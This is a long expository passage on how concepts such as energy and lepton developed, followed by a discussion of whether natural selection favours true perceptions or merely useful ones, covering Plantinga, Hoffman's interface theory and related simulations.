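The analogy was good, but friction was a problem for it. In Munich, Count Rumford had used a blunt tool to bore a cannon barrel under water, and the water boiled in less than three hours. He could apparently produce heat for as long as he kept boring, which is odd if heat is a fluid stored in the metal.

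James Joule, a brewer's son from Manchester, set out to measure how much heat a given amount of work produces. Joule, in *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, published in 1850, describes two lead weights of about 29 pounds each that turned a brass paddle wheel in a vessel of water as they fell. The weights dropped about 63 inches to his cellar floor, and he wound them up and released them twenty times. Before corrections, that comes to

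58 pounds × 5.25 feet × 20 ≈ 6,090 foot-pounds.

All this work warmed the water by little more than half a degree Fahrenheit. Joule believed he could read his thermometers to about one two-hundredth of a degree, which Young (2015), in *Heat, work and subtle fluids*, considers a little optimistic. Joule also corrected for heat exchanged with the room. When he rubbed pieces of cast iron together, he even allowed for the work lost as sound, which he estimated by comparison with a cello string.

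James Joule concluded that warming a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit takes as much work as a 772-pound weight does in falling one foot. The modern figure is 778. His early electrical experiments had given values from 587 to 1,040, and his paddle wheel gave 890 in 1845. By 1850 his values for water, mercury and cast iron all lay between 772 and 777. The close agreement between these materials was evidence that the heat did not come from some peculiarity of water.

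Young reports that Michael Faraday refereed Joule's paper for the Royal Society and objected to its conclusion that friction converts mechanical power into heat. Joule removed that conclusion. Faraday was wrong about heat, but his objection was logically reasonable, because a fixed exchange rate between two things does not show that one turns into the other. A bank can always give the same number of euros for a dollar without turning dollars into euros. Joule needed a theory as well as a measurement to conclude that mechanical power and heat were forms of a single quantity.

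### Helmholtz, and Kuhn's twelve pioneers

Hermann von Helmholtz, a 26-year-old surgeon in the Prussian army, had already published such a theory in 1847. One of his starting points was that nobody can get work out of nothing. Suppose that a set of bodies could move from one arrangement to another by one route, return by a different route, and give out work overall. Someone could then repeat the cycle forever and have a perpetual motion machine. If such machines are impossible, the work available between two arrangements must be the same by every route. We can therefore give each arrangement a number, V, for the work it can still supply, and as a body moves,

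½mv² + V = constant.

The first term is half of Leibniz's living force, and the second is what we now call potential energy. Helmholtz also derived the law from the assumption that all forces act along the lines between particles and depend only on distance. He then applied the law to heat, electricity and magnetism. According to Young, the engineer William Rankine introduced the terms "potential energy" and "actual energy" only in 1853.

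In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn named twelve people who had each grasped an essential part of energy conservation within about thirty years. *Scientific and Technical Understanding of Energy* lists the occupations of four of them: a ship's doctor (Robert Mayer), a brewer (Joule), an engineer (Ludvig Colding) and an army surgeon (Helmholtz). Kuhn thought three things explained the coincidence. Researchers had found many ways of converting one natural power into another, such as electricity into magnetism. They were concerned with the efficiency of engines. Some also believed that a single indestructible force underlies all of nature, an idea Kuhn associated with German *Naturphilosophie*.

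Later historians have disputed much of this. Katzir reports that scientists already knew many conversion processes in the late eighteenth century, and that closer study found no important contributor connected with *Naturphilosophie*. Colding turned out to have had no concept of energy. The claim that engines had an influence has better support, at least for Joule. *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from July 2026, expands the list to twenty pioneers and finds that nearly all of them had met some of the others or knew of their work.

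The twelve pioneers were not isolated, and they did not all arrive at the same concept. They had steam engines, batteries and Lagrange's mechanics in common. If they had been isolated and had suddenly arrived at the same concept, a concept nativist might say that experience had triggered something already in their minds. Inborn abilities surely helped, but human brains hardly changed between 1600 and 1840, so the date of the discovery must be due to what people had built and learned by then.

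### Why energy stays constant

Joule and Helmholtz had good evidence that energy is conserved, but a deeper explanation came only in 1918, when the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a theorem about systems whose laws follow from a principle of least action. Such a principle picks out the path a system actually takes from all the paths it might have taken. Noether showed that every continuous symmetry of such a system, meaning a smooth change that leaves its laws unchanged, comes with a quantity that stays constant. That quantity is energy if the laws are the same at all times, and momentum, the directed form of mv, if they are the same in all places. So Descartes and Leibniz had been arguing about two different quantities, which stay constant for different reasons.

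We can see the connection between energy and time in a simple case. Suppose that a particle of mass m moves along a line, and that its potential energy V depends on its position x and perhaps also on the time t. Its energy is E = ½mv² + V, which changes at the rate

dE/dt = v(m dv/dt + ∂V/∂x) + ∂V/∂t.

Newton's second law makes the bracket zero, because mass times acceleration equals the force, and the force is −∂V/∂x. That leaves

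dE/dt = ∂V/∂t.

The energy therefore stays constant if the rule that gives V does not itself change with time.

If that rule changed, we could build a perpetual motion machine. For example, if gravity were 10 per cent weaker at night, lifting a weight at night might take 900 joules, and lowering it by day would return 1,000. The machine would gain 100 joules every day.

Noether took up the subject because mathematicians at Göttingen wanted help with energy in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In that theory, space and time can change, so the symmetry behind energy conservation may be missing. For example, the expansion of the universe has stretched the oldest light we can detect by a factor of about 1,100, so each particle of that light has lost more than 99.9 per cent of its energy. Physicists disagree about whether to say that the energy went into the gravitational field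 or that it wasn't conserved.

The energy is hard to assign to the gravitational field because nobody can say how much energy the field has at a given point. A person in a freely falling lift feels no gravity, so for her the field nearby has almost vanished. Physicists can still define the total energy of an isolated system, such as a star far from anything else, but they have no generally accepted definition for the universe as a whole.

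The concept of energy therefore does not fit nature perfectly everywhere. It tracks a quantity that stays constant wherever the laws and the background do not change with time, including in every laboratory and power station. Neither Joule nor Helmholtz knew about that condition, so it could not have guided their choice of concept.

### A particle that physicists mistook for another

In 1935 the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa proposed that protons and neutrons hold together by exchanging a particle that nobody had seen. He took the idea from electromagnetism, in which charged particles exchange photons, the particles of light. The heavier the exchanged particle, the shorter the range of its force:

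mc² ≈ ħc / r.

The constant ħc is about 197 MeV times a femtometre, which is a millionth of a billionth of a metre. An MeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass. The nuclear force reaches about 2 femtometres, so the particle should weigh about 100 MeV. An electron weighs about 0.5 MeV and a proton 938 MeV.

A year or two later, Carl Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer found a particle of roughly the right mass in cosmic rays, the fast particles that arrive from space. It was the muon, which weighs 106 MeV and has almost nothing to do with the nuclear force, but many physicists took it to be Yukawa's particle. Early evidence counted against this, because the muon passed through thick metal plates much more easily than a strongly interacting particle should.

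In 1940 Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Gentaro Araki worked out a way to test the identification. When a positive Yukawa particle comes to rest in matter, the positively charged nuclei should repel it, so it has time to decay. A nucleus should attract a negative one and capture it before it decays. Marcello Conversi, Ettore Pancini and Oreste Piccioni carried out the test in Rome during and after the war. They used magnetised iron to separate positive from negative particles, stopped them in a block of material, and counted how many decayed.

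In iron, the positive particles decayed and the negative ones mostly did not, as the theory predicted. But in 1946 the three physicists replaced the iron with carbon, and most of the negative particles decayed too. Enrico Fermi, Edward Teller and Victor Weisskopf calculated that carbon nuclei were capturing them about a trillion times more slowly than they would capture Yukawa's particle. In 1947 Cecil Powell's group in Bristol found Yukawa's particle, the pion, in photographic plates exposed to cosmic rays. It weighs about 140 MeV and usually decays into a muon.

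The iron result had matched what was expected of Yukawa's particles, but for a different reason. An iron nucleus has 26 protons and a carbon nucleus has 6, so iron pulls a negative muon in much closer, and even a very weak force has time to capture it. Someone who had tested only iron could have kept believing that muons were Yukawa's particles, just as someone who watches a frog only at its pond could believe that the frog detects food.

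### From light particles to leptons

In 1948 the physicist Léon Rosenfeld, following a suggestion by Christian Møller, introduced the word "lepton" for particles of small mass. He took it from the Greek *leptos*, meaning small or thin, to go with "nucleon", the word for protons and neutrons. At the time the name suited electrons and neutrinos, which were far lighter than protons and did not interact through the strong force. Even the muon, later classified as a lepton, has about a ninth of a proton's mass.

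In 1975 Martin Perl and colleagues at a laboratory in California reported 64 unusual collisions between electrons and their antiparticles. Each collision produced one electron and one muon of opposite charge and no other particle they could detect, yet a good deal of energy was missing. The best explanation was that each collision had made a pair of new, short-lived particles, one of which decayed into an electron and the other into a muon, while undetected neutrinos carried off the missing energy. The new particle, the tau, behaved like a heavier muon. Its mass is about 1,777 MeV, nearly twice that of a proton.

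Physicists could have decided that the tau was too heavy to be a lepton, but they instead stopped requiring leptons to be light. A lepton is now a particle that has no known parts, is not subject to the strong force and has a spin of one-half. Spin is a fixed amount of angular momentum that each kind of particle has. Without the condition on spin, photons would be leptons too. The six known leptons are the electron, the muon, the tau and a neutrino for each.

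De Benedetto (2022), in *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies*, discusses a similar change in the concept of a fish. If a fish is defined as an animal that lives in water, a whale is a fish and a mudskipper is a doubtful case, because it can survive on land for a while. If a fish is defined as an aquatic vertebrate with gills and fins, a whale is not a fish, but a mudskipper clearly is.

Such changes may be discoveries or just new uses of old words. Brigandt (2006) argues in *Scientific Practice, Conceptual Change, and the Nature of Concepts* that scientists use each concept to pursue a particular goal, and that changing what the concept refers to can be rational if it serves that goal. His example is homology, the biological concept of the same structure in different species, such as a human arm and a whale's flipper.

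His account works well for "lepton". Physicists wanted to group particles that behave alike. The pion is much lighter than the tau, but it isn't a lepton like the tau, because it interacts through the strong force and so behaves quite differently in matter. Physicists were free to choose the word, but lightness would have been a poor guide to how particles behave whatever word they chose.

Our ancestors could not have noticed the evidence that changed these concepts. At sea level, roughly one muon a minute passes through every square centimetre of ground, so muons passed through our ancestors all their lives. But people cannot feel them, and a muon at rest lasts on average about two millionths of a second. Even Joule's experiment, which needed only weights, water and a thermometer, depended on a temperature change too small to feel by hand.

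### Do theories undergo natural selection?

If natural selection could not fit these concepts to the world, perhaps a similar process among theories did. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Karl Popper described science as a natural selection of hypotheses. He argued that Einstein and an amoeba both try solutions and eliminate errors, but an amoeba may die of its mistakes, whereas Einstein could look for flaws in a theory and discard it without dying himself. Popper thought that science aims at truth, but he denied that survival proves a theory true, because a theory that has survived so far may still fail.

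The psychologist Donald Campbell extended the idea to every gain in knowledge, from the evolution of eyes to creative thought. He argued that each gain requires "blind variation and selective retention". By "blind" he meant that nobody can know in advance which variations will work, not that all variations are equally likely.

Bas van Fraassen drew a more sceptical conclusion in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that scientists drop theories that make false predictions, so it is no surprise that the ones they keep make true ones. In a passage quoted in *On the Darwinian explanation of the success of science* (2006), he writes that "only the successful theories survive". He was replying to the many philosophers who think that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. He gave the example of mice, which run from cats because mice that did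 not run left no descendants, and said that we don't explain this behaviour by saying that mice correctly perceive cats as enemies.

On this view, a surviving theory only needs to be empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. It could be quite wrong about leptons, as long as it correctly predicted every instrument reading.

Van Fraassen is right that selection explains why physicists now have successful theories, but it doesn't explain why any one of those theories succeeds. Peter Lipton compared this to a club that admits only people with red hair. The admission rule explains why all the members have red hair, but to explain why a particular member has it, we have to look at something like her genes.

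Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, argues that truth best explains why a scientific theory succeeds. Rain explains why the streets are wet, but saying that everything looks as if it were raining does not. He thinks that saying a theory succeeds because it is empirically adequate is just as empty. Van Fraassen can consistently reply that we need not explain a theory's success any further, but this position is harder to accept when theories predict new kinds of fact.

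### Predictions of new facts

In 1985 the philosopher James Robert Brown accepted that selection among theories explains how well current ones organise known facts, but he thought it did not explain why they so often predict new facts correctly. When physicists choose a theory because it fits the data, they can use only the data they already have.

The discovery of the neutrino involved both energy and leptons. In one kind of radioactive decay, a nucleus appeared to emit only an electron. If nothing else were emitted, electrons from the same kind of nucleus should have had practically the same energy, but the measured energies varied widely. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy is not conserved in such decays. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle carries off the missing energy. Physicists later worked out how often such particles should interact with matter.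 In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected them beside a nuclear reactor, a kind of machine that did not exist in 1930.

Many theories could have fitted the measurements of 1930, and most would have predicted nothing in particular about reactors. Cowan and Reines's result is what we should expect if Pauli's particle is real, but a remarkable coincidence if it is only a useful fiction.

However, false theories sometimes predict new facts too. In 1849 James Thomson used Carnot's theory, which assumed an indestructible caloric that does not exist, to calculate that pressure slightly lowers the freezing point of water. His brother William, later Lord Kelvin, measured the effect soon afterwards and found that it closely matched the prediction. Realists answer that the prediction depended on a part of Carnot's theory that physicists kept after they gave up caloric. Rudolf Clausius did save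 most of the theory in 1850, by assuming that an engine turns some of its heat into work.

This answer is reasonable, but it is much easier to give in hindsight. In 1849 nobody could have been sure which part of Carnot's theory had led to the successful prediction. A successful new prediction is therefore strong evidence that something in a theory tracks the world, but weaker evidence about which of its concepts does.

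### Guesses that earlier theories guided

Selection among theories also differs from natural selection in how the candidates arise. Mutations are accidents, but physicists use what they already know when they propose a theory. Yukawa modeled his theory on electromagnetism and estimated his particle's mass from the range of the nuclear force. Pauli used the conservation of energy to work out what sort of particle must be missing.

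Campbell's answer to this objection was that whatever guides a guess is itself knowledge that people or their ancestors gained by earlier blind trials. Yukawa could rely on electromagnetism because physicists had spent more than a century proposing and rejecting theories of it. Campbell's answer is plausible, though nobody could trace all those trials back to check it. It also suggests where a physicist might get the 40 bits needed to pick one hypothesis out of a trillion. If each of ten generations of physicists left the next with four more bits of reliable guidance, the tenth would pass on all 40.

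Such guidance does not always help. Yukawa's estimate of the mass was good enough to make physicists expect a particle of about 100 MeV, which is partly why they mistook the muon for Yukawa's particle for about ten years. He also had no guarantee that an analogy with electromagnetism would hold inside a nucleus, and it held only in part. Physicists now think that the pion consists of a quark and an antiquark, and that pion exchange only approximately describes how protons and neutrons attract each other.

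## Whether selection favours true representations or only useful ones

Physicists learned that the muon was not Yukawa's particle by reading counters and examining tracks in photographic plates. They relied on eyes and brains shaped by natural selection, which favours whatever helps animals reproduce, whether or not it is accurate. If selection has left people with useful errors, physicists might misread the counters too, and experiments would give us much weaker reason to trust concepts such as energy and lepton.

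Quine thought that creatures with badly wrong expectations would die out. Stephen Stich, Alvin Plantinga and Donald Hoffman each give a different reason to think he was too optimistic.

### Errors that pay

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stich argues that an animal that assumes danger on slight evidence will be wrong more often than a calmer one, and may still live longer. Suppose that an animal often hears the grass rustle, and that a snake causes one rustle in fifty. Running away costs 1 unit of energy, and staying near a snake costs the equivalent of 200. The average cost per rustle is then

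- 1 if the animal always runs,
- 200/50 = 4 if it never runs,
- 1/50 = 0.02 if it runs only from snakes.

An animal that takes every rustle for a snake is wrong 98 per cent of the time, yet it does better than one that takes every rustle for the wind and is right 98 per cent of the time. So selection can favour the less accurate of two animals. But an animal that could tell the difference would do better than either, so selection should favour sharper hearing as long as it uses less than the 0.98 units per rustle that it saves. Stich answers that accuracy often takes too much time or brain tissue, and that selection can't favour a better method of reasoning if no mutation ever produced one.

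The jumpy animal may also have no false belief. People insure their houses without believing that the houses will burn down, and an animal could run because there might be a snake. Believing that there is a snake differs from guarding against one, and the difference matters when one belief affects many decisions. A forager who believed that every patch of grass hid a snake would also stop gathering seeds there. Christopher Stephens concluded in 2001 that, in a broad range of circumstances though not all, selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs.

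Perception may also contain useful errors. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and survives because it flees early. The commenter adds that Adrienne Prettyman has described real cases in which people misjudge space in ways that help them tell things apart. But if Peacocke's animal sees every distance as a third shorter than it is, its perception still varies with the real distance, so it tracks distance in the sense this report uses, even though it is inaccurate.

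### Plantinga's tiger

Plantinga thinks the problem extends to all human beliefs. He has defended his argument since the early 1990s, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Selection acts on what animals do, and on their beliefs only through what they do.
2. A belief leads to action only together with a desire, and many false beliefs would lead to the right action if combined with suitable desires.
3. So if naturalism and evolution are both true, it is improbable, or at least impossible to say, that human faculties are reliable. (Naturalism here means that there is no God or anything like God.)
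4. Someone who accepts both and sees this has a reason to distrust all her beliefs, including her belief in naturalism and evolution.

In one of Plantinga's examples, a prehistoric man called Paul meets a tiger. Paul thinks it is a friendly cat and wants to pet it, but he believes the best way to pet it is to run away. He is therefore as likely to survive as someone who understands tigers.

Paul's errors serve him well only if he meets no animals but tigers. If he believes that running away is how to pet any animal, he will also run from a puppy. If he believes it only of tigers, he needs another pair of matching errors for lions and another for snakes. The frog in the laboratory swallowed lead pellets because its response worked only in the pond. Paul's errors would likewise fail him in a new situation, unless they happened to suit that one too. An accurate idea of what tigers do can guide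 him whether he wants to avoid one, trap one or steal its kill.

In *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011), Plantinga supports step 3 with a calculation. If someone has a thousand independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true, the chance that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸. The chance is this small because the calculation treats the beliefs as independent. But people form thousands of beliefs with the same pair of eyes, and those beliefs tend to be right or wrong together. If a person instead has ten independent faculties, each with an even chance of being reliable, the chance that at least eight of them are reliable is 56/1,024, or about 5 per cent. Neither number is a serious estimate, because nobody has a good reason to start from even odds.

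Plantinga also has a more abstract argument for step 3. If a belief is a brain state, its electrical and chemical properties may cause behaviour without its meaning playing any part. In that case, selection could not favour true meanings over false ones. This is a real difficulty for theories of meaning but less of one for tracking, because whether a brain state varies with the presence of tigers is a physical matter, and that variation affects survival.

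### Perception as a desktop

Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and rectangular, but the file itself is a pattern of electrical charges that is neither. The icon is useful because it hides this pattern. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash claim in *The interface theory of perception* that perception works the same way, and Hoffman extends the claim to space, time and physical objects. He wrote in a contribution to Edge's *WHAT SCIENTIFIC IDEA IS READY FOR RETIREMENT?* (2014) that people should take their perceptions seriously, and so avoid cliffs and snakes, but should not take them literally.

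In the theory's central example, an animal can have too much of a resource. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, adapt this example to a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. Suppose the frog can tell apart only four kinds of pool. If it is "veridical", it divides the range of saltiness into four bands, from fresh to very salty. If it has an interface, it groups pools by how many eggs would hatch, so water that is much too fresh looks the same to it as water that is much too salty. The frog with the interface will choose better places to lay, because it doesn't use any of its four percepts to distinguish levels of saltiness at which equally many eggs would hatch.

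The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* argues that this comparison is unfair to the veridical animal. Two of the animal's four bands meet at the ideal amount, so it can't tell the best conditions from decent ones. An animal with the same number of percepts but better-placed boundaries would do better and still see the amounts in the right order.

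### A game in which seeing less wins

*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) describes a mathematical game in which different ways of perceiving compete. Two agents each take one of three territories, and each territory holds between 1 and 100 units of food. A "truth" agent sees exactly how much food every territory holds. A "simple" agent sees a territory as green if its food is above some threshold and red if not, and it picks a green one if it can. Because seeing more takes more time, the simple agent chooses first whenever it meets a truth agent.

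If m is the largest possible amount and b is the threshold, a simple agent that chooses first can expect

(b/m)³ × (b + 1)/2 + [1 − (b/m)³] × (m + b + 1)/2.

Here (b/m)³ is the chance that all three territories are red, (b + 1)/2 is the average food in a red one, and (m + b + 1)/2 is the average in a green one. The best threshold is m/√3, which is about 58 when m is 100, and it gives the simple agent 69.7 units on average. A random choice would yield 50.5, and perfect knowledge would yield 75.5. So one bit of information per territory gives the agent about three quarters of the improvement over random choice that perfect knowledge would give.

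We can use the same rules to work out what each agent earns, on average, against each kind of opponent:

| | Against truth | Against simple |
|---|---|---|
| Truth earns | 63 | 55 |
| Simple earns | 70 | 59 |

The simple agent scores higher against either opponent, so simple agents will take over the population. Mark and colleagues also deduct the extra energy the truth agent uses from its score, which puts it further behind.

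This game is a weak argument for perception as a desktop, because the simple agent sees nothing false. Green territories do have more food than red ones. Mark and colleagues themselves class its strategy as "critical realist", meaning that relations among its perceptions reflect relations in the world. The losing strategy is to gather detail however much effort it takes.

They also report simulations in which interface strategies drive both kinds of realist to extinction. But they define an interface strategy as any way of mapping the world to perceptions, so every realist strategy counts as one too. The best interface strategy therefore can't do worse than the best realist one. Whether the winning strategy is also realist depends on what the animals have to do.

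### "Fitness beats truth"

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues moved from simulations to a theorem. They compare two animals that receive the same signals from the world. Both know how common each state of the world is, how often it produces each signal and how much fitness it gives. The Truth animal works out the most probable state behind each signal, then chooses the signal whose most probable state gives the most fitness. The Fitness-only animal averages the fitness of all the states that could lie behind each signal, weighted by their probabilities given that signal, and chooses the signal with the highest average.

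Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods. One is worth 20 but makes up only a seventh of what is available. The others are worth 4 and 3 and make up three sevenths each. The food worth 4 gives off signal 1 three times out of four and signal 2 otherwise, while the other two foods do the reverse. It follows that

- behind signal 1, the chances of the foods worth 20, 4 and 3 are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, for an average of 5;
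- behind signal 2, they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, for an average of 6.6.

The Truth animal reasons that signal 1 probably means a payoff of 4 and signal 2 probably means a payoff of 3, so it chooses signal 1 and averages 5. The Fitness-only animal chooses signal 2 and averages 6.6.

According to the theorem, if payoffs and probabilities can take any values at all, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

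(n − 3)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of signals the animals can tell apart. That is one third for four signals, a half for five, and about 98 per cent for a hundred. The proof begins with the observation that Fitness-only always picks the signal with the best average payoff, so Truth can at most match it, and matches it only when both pick the same signal. In a 2017 preprint, Prakash and colleagues put the chance of that at 2/(n − 1), by dividing the n ways of agreeing by the number of pairs of different signals. This is hard to justify. Two people who each pick one of n signals at random agree with a chance of 1/n, and for two signals the preprint's formula gives a probability of 2. The two animals don't choose independently either, since both use the same probabilities and payoffs. The exact bound therefore deserves little weight, but the first part of the proof is sound, because nothing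 can beat the best average payoff at getting a good average payoff.

Yet the winning animal still relies on knowledge of the world. To calculate 6.6, it has to know that one item in five behind signal 2 is the rich food. The Truth animal knew this too, but discarded it when it settled on the single most likely food. A person who reasoned "this is probably the poor food, but it could well be the rich one" would believe nothing false and would pick signal 2. Worden (2024), in *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, disputes the theorem on similar grounds. He argues that "fitness needs truth" because the fittest possible animal acts as if it had solved an equation much like Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

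Prakash and colleagues would answer that they gave both animals a model of the world only so that the two could compete on equal terms. In the abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), they state the result for anyone who assumes that perception is an inference about the objective world, though they reject that assumption themselves. But then the theorem compares two animals that, in their view, could not exist, and it does not cover an animal that averages payoffs without representing what produces them.

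### Four territories and two goals

Each of these contests has a single payoff function. The following example has two, one for each goal an agent may pursue. Territories hold 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of something, equally often, and the agent chooses between two territories drawn independently. The payoffs for the four amounts are 1, 3, 3 and 1 under goal A, and 1, 1, 3 and 3 under goal B. The agent always knows which goal it has, but it may not be able to tell all the amounts apart.

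Suppose that it sees 2 and 3 as green and 1 and 4 as red. On goal A, green pays 3 and red pays 1. At least one of the two territories is green three times out of four, so the agent earns

¾ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.5,

which is the most that anyone could earn. On goal B, however, green territories pay 1 or 3 equally often, and so do red ones. The agent might as well choose blindly, and it earns 2. If it instead groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, it earns 2 on A and 2.5 on B.

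| What the agent can tell apart | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} from {1, 4} | 2.5 | 2 |
| {1, 2} from {3, 4} | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 from 3 from {2, 4} | 2.375 | 2.375 |
| All four amounts | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Averaging the goals does not rescue the interface. The average payoffs for the four amounts are 1, 2, 3 and 2, so an agent that perceived only average usefulness would see amounts 2 and 4 as the same. That agent falls short on both goals, as the table shows, because one of those two amounts is always better than the other when the agent has to choose. To earn 2.5 on both goals, the agent has to distinguish all four amounts.

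That agent is also prepared for a goal it has never had. If goal C has payoffs of 1, 3, 1 and 3, the agent only needs to learn which amounts now have high payoffs, whereas either of the two-colour agents would have to guess again. Usefulness can lead to tracking in this way because the agent keeps each distinction for the sake of A and B, and can then use it under conditions that did not produce it.

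But the agent need not see 3 as lying between 2 and 4. It could see the amounts 1 to 4 as blue, yellow, red and green, or as four smells, and swapping these perceptions around in any way would not change its payoff. Dalla Riva proves the general version of this in *Between Interface and Truth*. If one fixed set of perceptions has to serve many tasks, selection favours keeping exactly the distinctions that the tasks require, however the perceptions are labelled. Selection therefore preserves these distinctions without requiring perceptions to resemble what they represent. Hoffman is right that an icon need not look like its file, but a user who has to open different files for different purposes still needs a different icon for each.

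A representation can carry more information and still be less useful for a task. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026, preprint) examines all 15 ways of grouping four equally likely states. For a task that needs one particular distinction, a grouping that carries 1 bit can allow perfect answers, while another that carries 1.5 bits allows correct answers only three times out of four, because it merges two states that the agent must tell apart. Splitting a group further never lowers the best possible score, as long as the extra detail carries no penalty. Only the grouping that keeps all four states apart is sufficient to solve all three of the paper's tasks.

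### When usefulness depends on more than one fact

Manolo Martínez argues in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019) that Hoffman's case works only for animals that respond to single cues. An animal can often tell what is useful only by combining information that reaches it in different ways.

Suppose an animal is short of salt on half of all days, and half of all pools are salty. Drinking is good for it if it lacks salt and the pool is salty, or if it has enough salt and the pool is fresh. If the animal knows only whether it needs salt, or only whether the pool is salty, it has an even chance of judging correctly whether to drink. If it knows both, it is always right. So its tongue can't detect just "good to drink", because that depends on the animal's body as well as the water. Something in the animal has to register how salty the water is, which doesn't depend on what the animal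 needs.

Hoffman could reply that the animal might be aware only of the verdict, good or bad. That is possible, but a state that registers saltiness and helps guide drinking is a representation whether or not the animal is aware of it. With only a verdict, the animal also would not know what to do when a pool is bad. Dalla Riva recounts an earlier objection to the interface theory, that an animal that perceives only that something is wrong does not know in which direction to correct it.

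### Simulations with changing goals

Berke and colleagues tested what changing goals do to simulated animals. They took over the design that Hoffman's group had used, with eleven amounts of a resource and animals that see each amount as either red or green. They called a way of seeing veridical if it respects the order of the amounts, so that all the red ones are smaller than all the green ones or the reverse. Only about 1 per cent of the 2,048 possible ways of colouring eleven amounts pass this test. Each simulation went like this:

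1. A thousand animals start with random colourings.
2. In each of 100 rounds, every animal chooses among 2 to 11 resources. It knows what each amount currently pays, works out whether red or green is the better bet, and takes a resource of that colour.
3. Animals leave offspring in proportion to their total payoff. Each of an offspring's eleven colours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping.
4. This repeats for 1,500 generations.

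The payoffs either stayed the same in every round or came from a pool of up to 2,000 tasks. An animal could change its choices from task to task but not its colours. Berke and colleagues ran a thousand simulations for each pool size.

With one task, the most common colouring at the end was veridical in only 8 per cent of simulations, much as Hoffman's group had found. The figure rose to 12 per cent with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. With 2,000 tasks, most of the surviving animals divided the amounts nearly in half.

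The tasks in the pool were random and often alike, which is partly why so many were needed. In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used only two tasks and varied how much their payoffs overlapped. When the two were almost identical, 90 per cent of simulations ended with a non-veridical colouring. At about 50 per cent overlap, 91 per cent ended with a veridical one, and at about 10 per cent overlap all of them did.

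The order of the amounts matters in these simulations, although relabelling made no difference in the example with four territories. The animals have only two colours for eleven amounts, so they have to merge some. Because neighbouring amounts have similar payoffs, merging neighbours does the least harm over many tasks, though it still doesn't matter which half is red. Berke and colleagues would expect no such advantage if payoffs varied erratically from one amount to the next.

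"Veridical" is a strong word for the perception of an animal that can tell only whether there is more or less than about five and a half of something. A larger worry is the rule that colours can't change with the task. An animal with a different colouring for each goal could earn the maximum on all of them without ever seeing the amounts in order. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception doesn't switch like this. For instance, one line of the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer after people measure both and find them equal. However, they acknowledge that psychologists still dispute how far goals affect perception, and they present their conclusion as conditional. Even if an animal did switch, its eyes would have to deliver enough information for every colouring. With colourings for both A and B in the example with four territories, they would have to distinguish all four amounts.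 The animal would therefore still depend on the fuller representation, but at an earlier stage.

In 2012 Hoffman and Manish Singh saw "no principled reason why" serving more goals should make perception truer, as Berke and colleagues quote them, but they left the question open until someone built detailed models. Singh and Prakash later answered other critics in *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, some years before these simulations. The nearest thing to a reply is in the preprint of the theorem, where Prakash and colleagues say that their result also holds when payoffs change, because at any moment the payoffs are the same for both animals. That is correct, but it supports their critics, because when payoffs change the Fitness-only animal has to recalculate its averages, and it can do so only if it has kept track of which states of the world produce each signal.

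In another mathematical argument, which Dalla Riva summarises, Hoffman's group proved that a payoff function hardly ever preserves the structure of the world, such as its order, when there are many possible states. If n amounts of a resource have n different payoffs, the payoffs can be arranged in n! orders, and they steadily rise or steadily fall in only two of these. For eleven amounts, that is 2 in about 40 million. But the result applies to a single payoff function chosen at random from all conceivable ones. Real payoff functions are seldom so irregular, and animals have more than one.

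Together, these results favour a limited kind of realism. An animal with one narrow need can get by with an interface. Berke and colleagues give the dung beetle as a possible example, since it may only ever want one thing from a ball of dung. A human uses the same branch as a weapon, a walking stick and firewood, and so has reason to perceive its length, weight and dryness separately. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, Angelucci et al. also reject Hoffman's conclusion on the basis of a more realistic model of the environment. But these arguments apply only to distinctions that affected survival, so they don't cover the one between an electron and a muon.

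### The Milvian bridge

The philosophers Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins think it is a mistake to ask whether evolution supports or undermines human beliefs in general. For each subject, they ask for a separate argument that links the truth of that kind of belief to the success of those who hold it. They call any such argument a "Milvian bridge", after the bridge in Rome where the emperor Constantine defeated a rival in 312 and credited his victory to the truth of Christianity.

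One way to test for a bridge is to ask whether selection would have favoured different beliefs if the facts had been different. If cliffs had been safe to walk off, our ancestors would have gained nothing by stopping at the edge, so there is a bridge for beliefs about cliffs, and for most everyday beliefs about middle-sized objects. But if there had been four kinds of neutrino instead of three, and nothing else had changed, our ancestors would have hunted and raised children exactly as they did, so there is no direct bridge for beliefs about leptons.

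Griffiths and Wilkins apply the same reasoning to morality and religion, but find no link there between the truth of beliefs and their evolutionary success. They explain moral beliefs by the benefits of cooperation, which people would have gained whether or not moral facts existed. Many philosophers dispute this, but the dispute doesn't affect the reasoning about physics.

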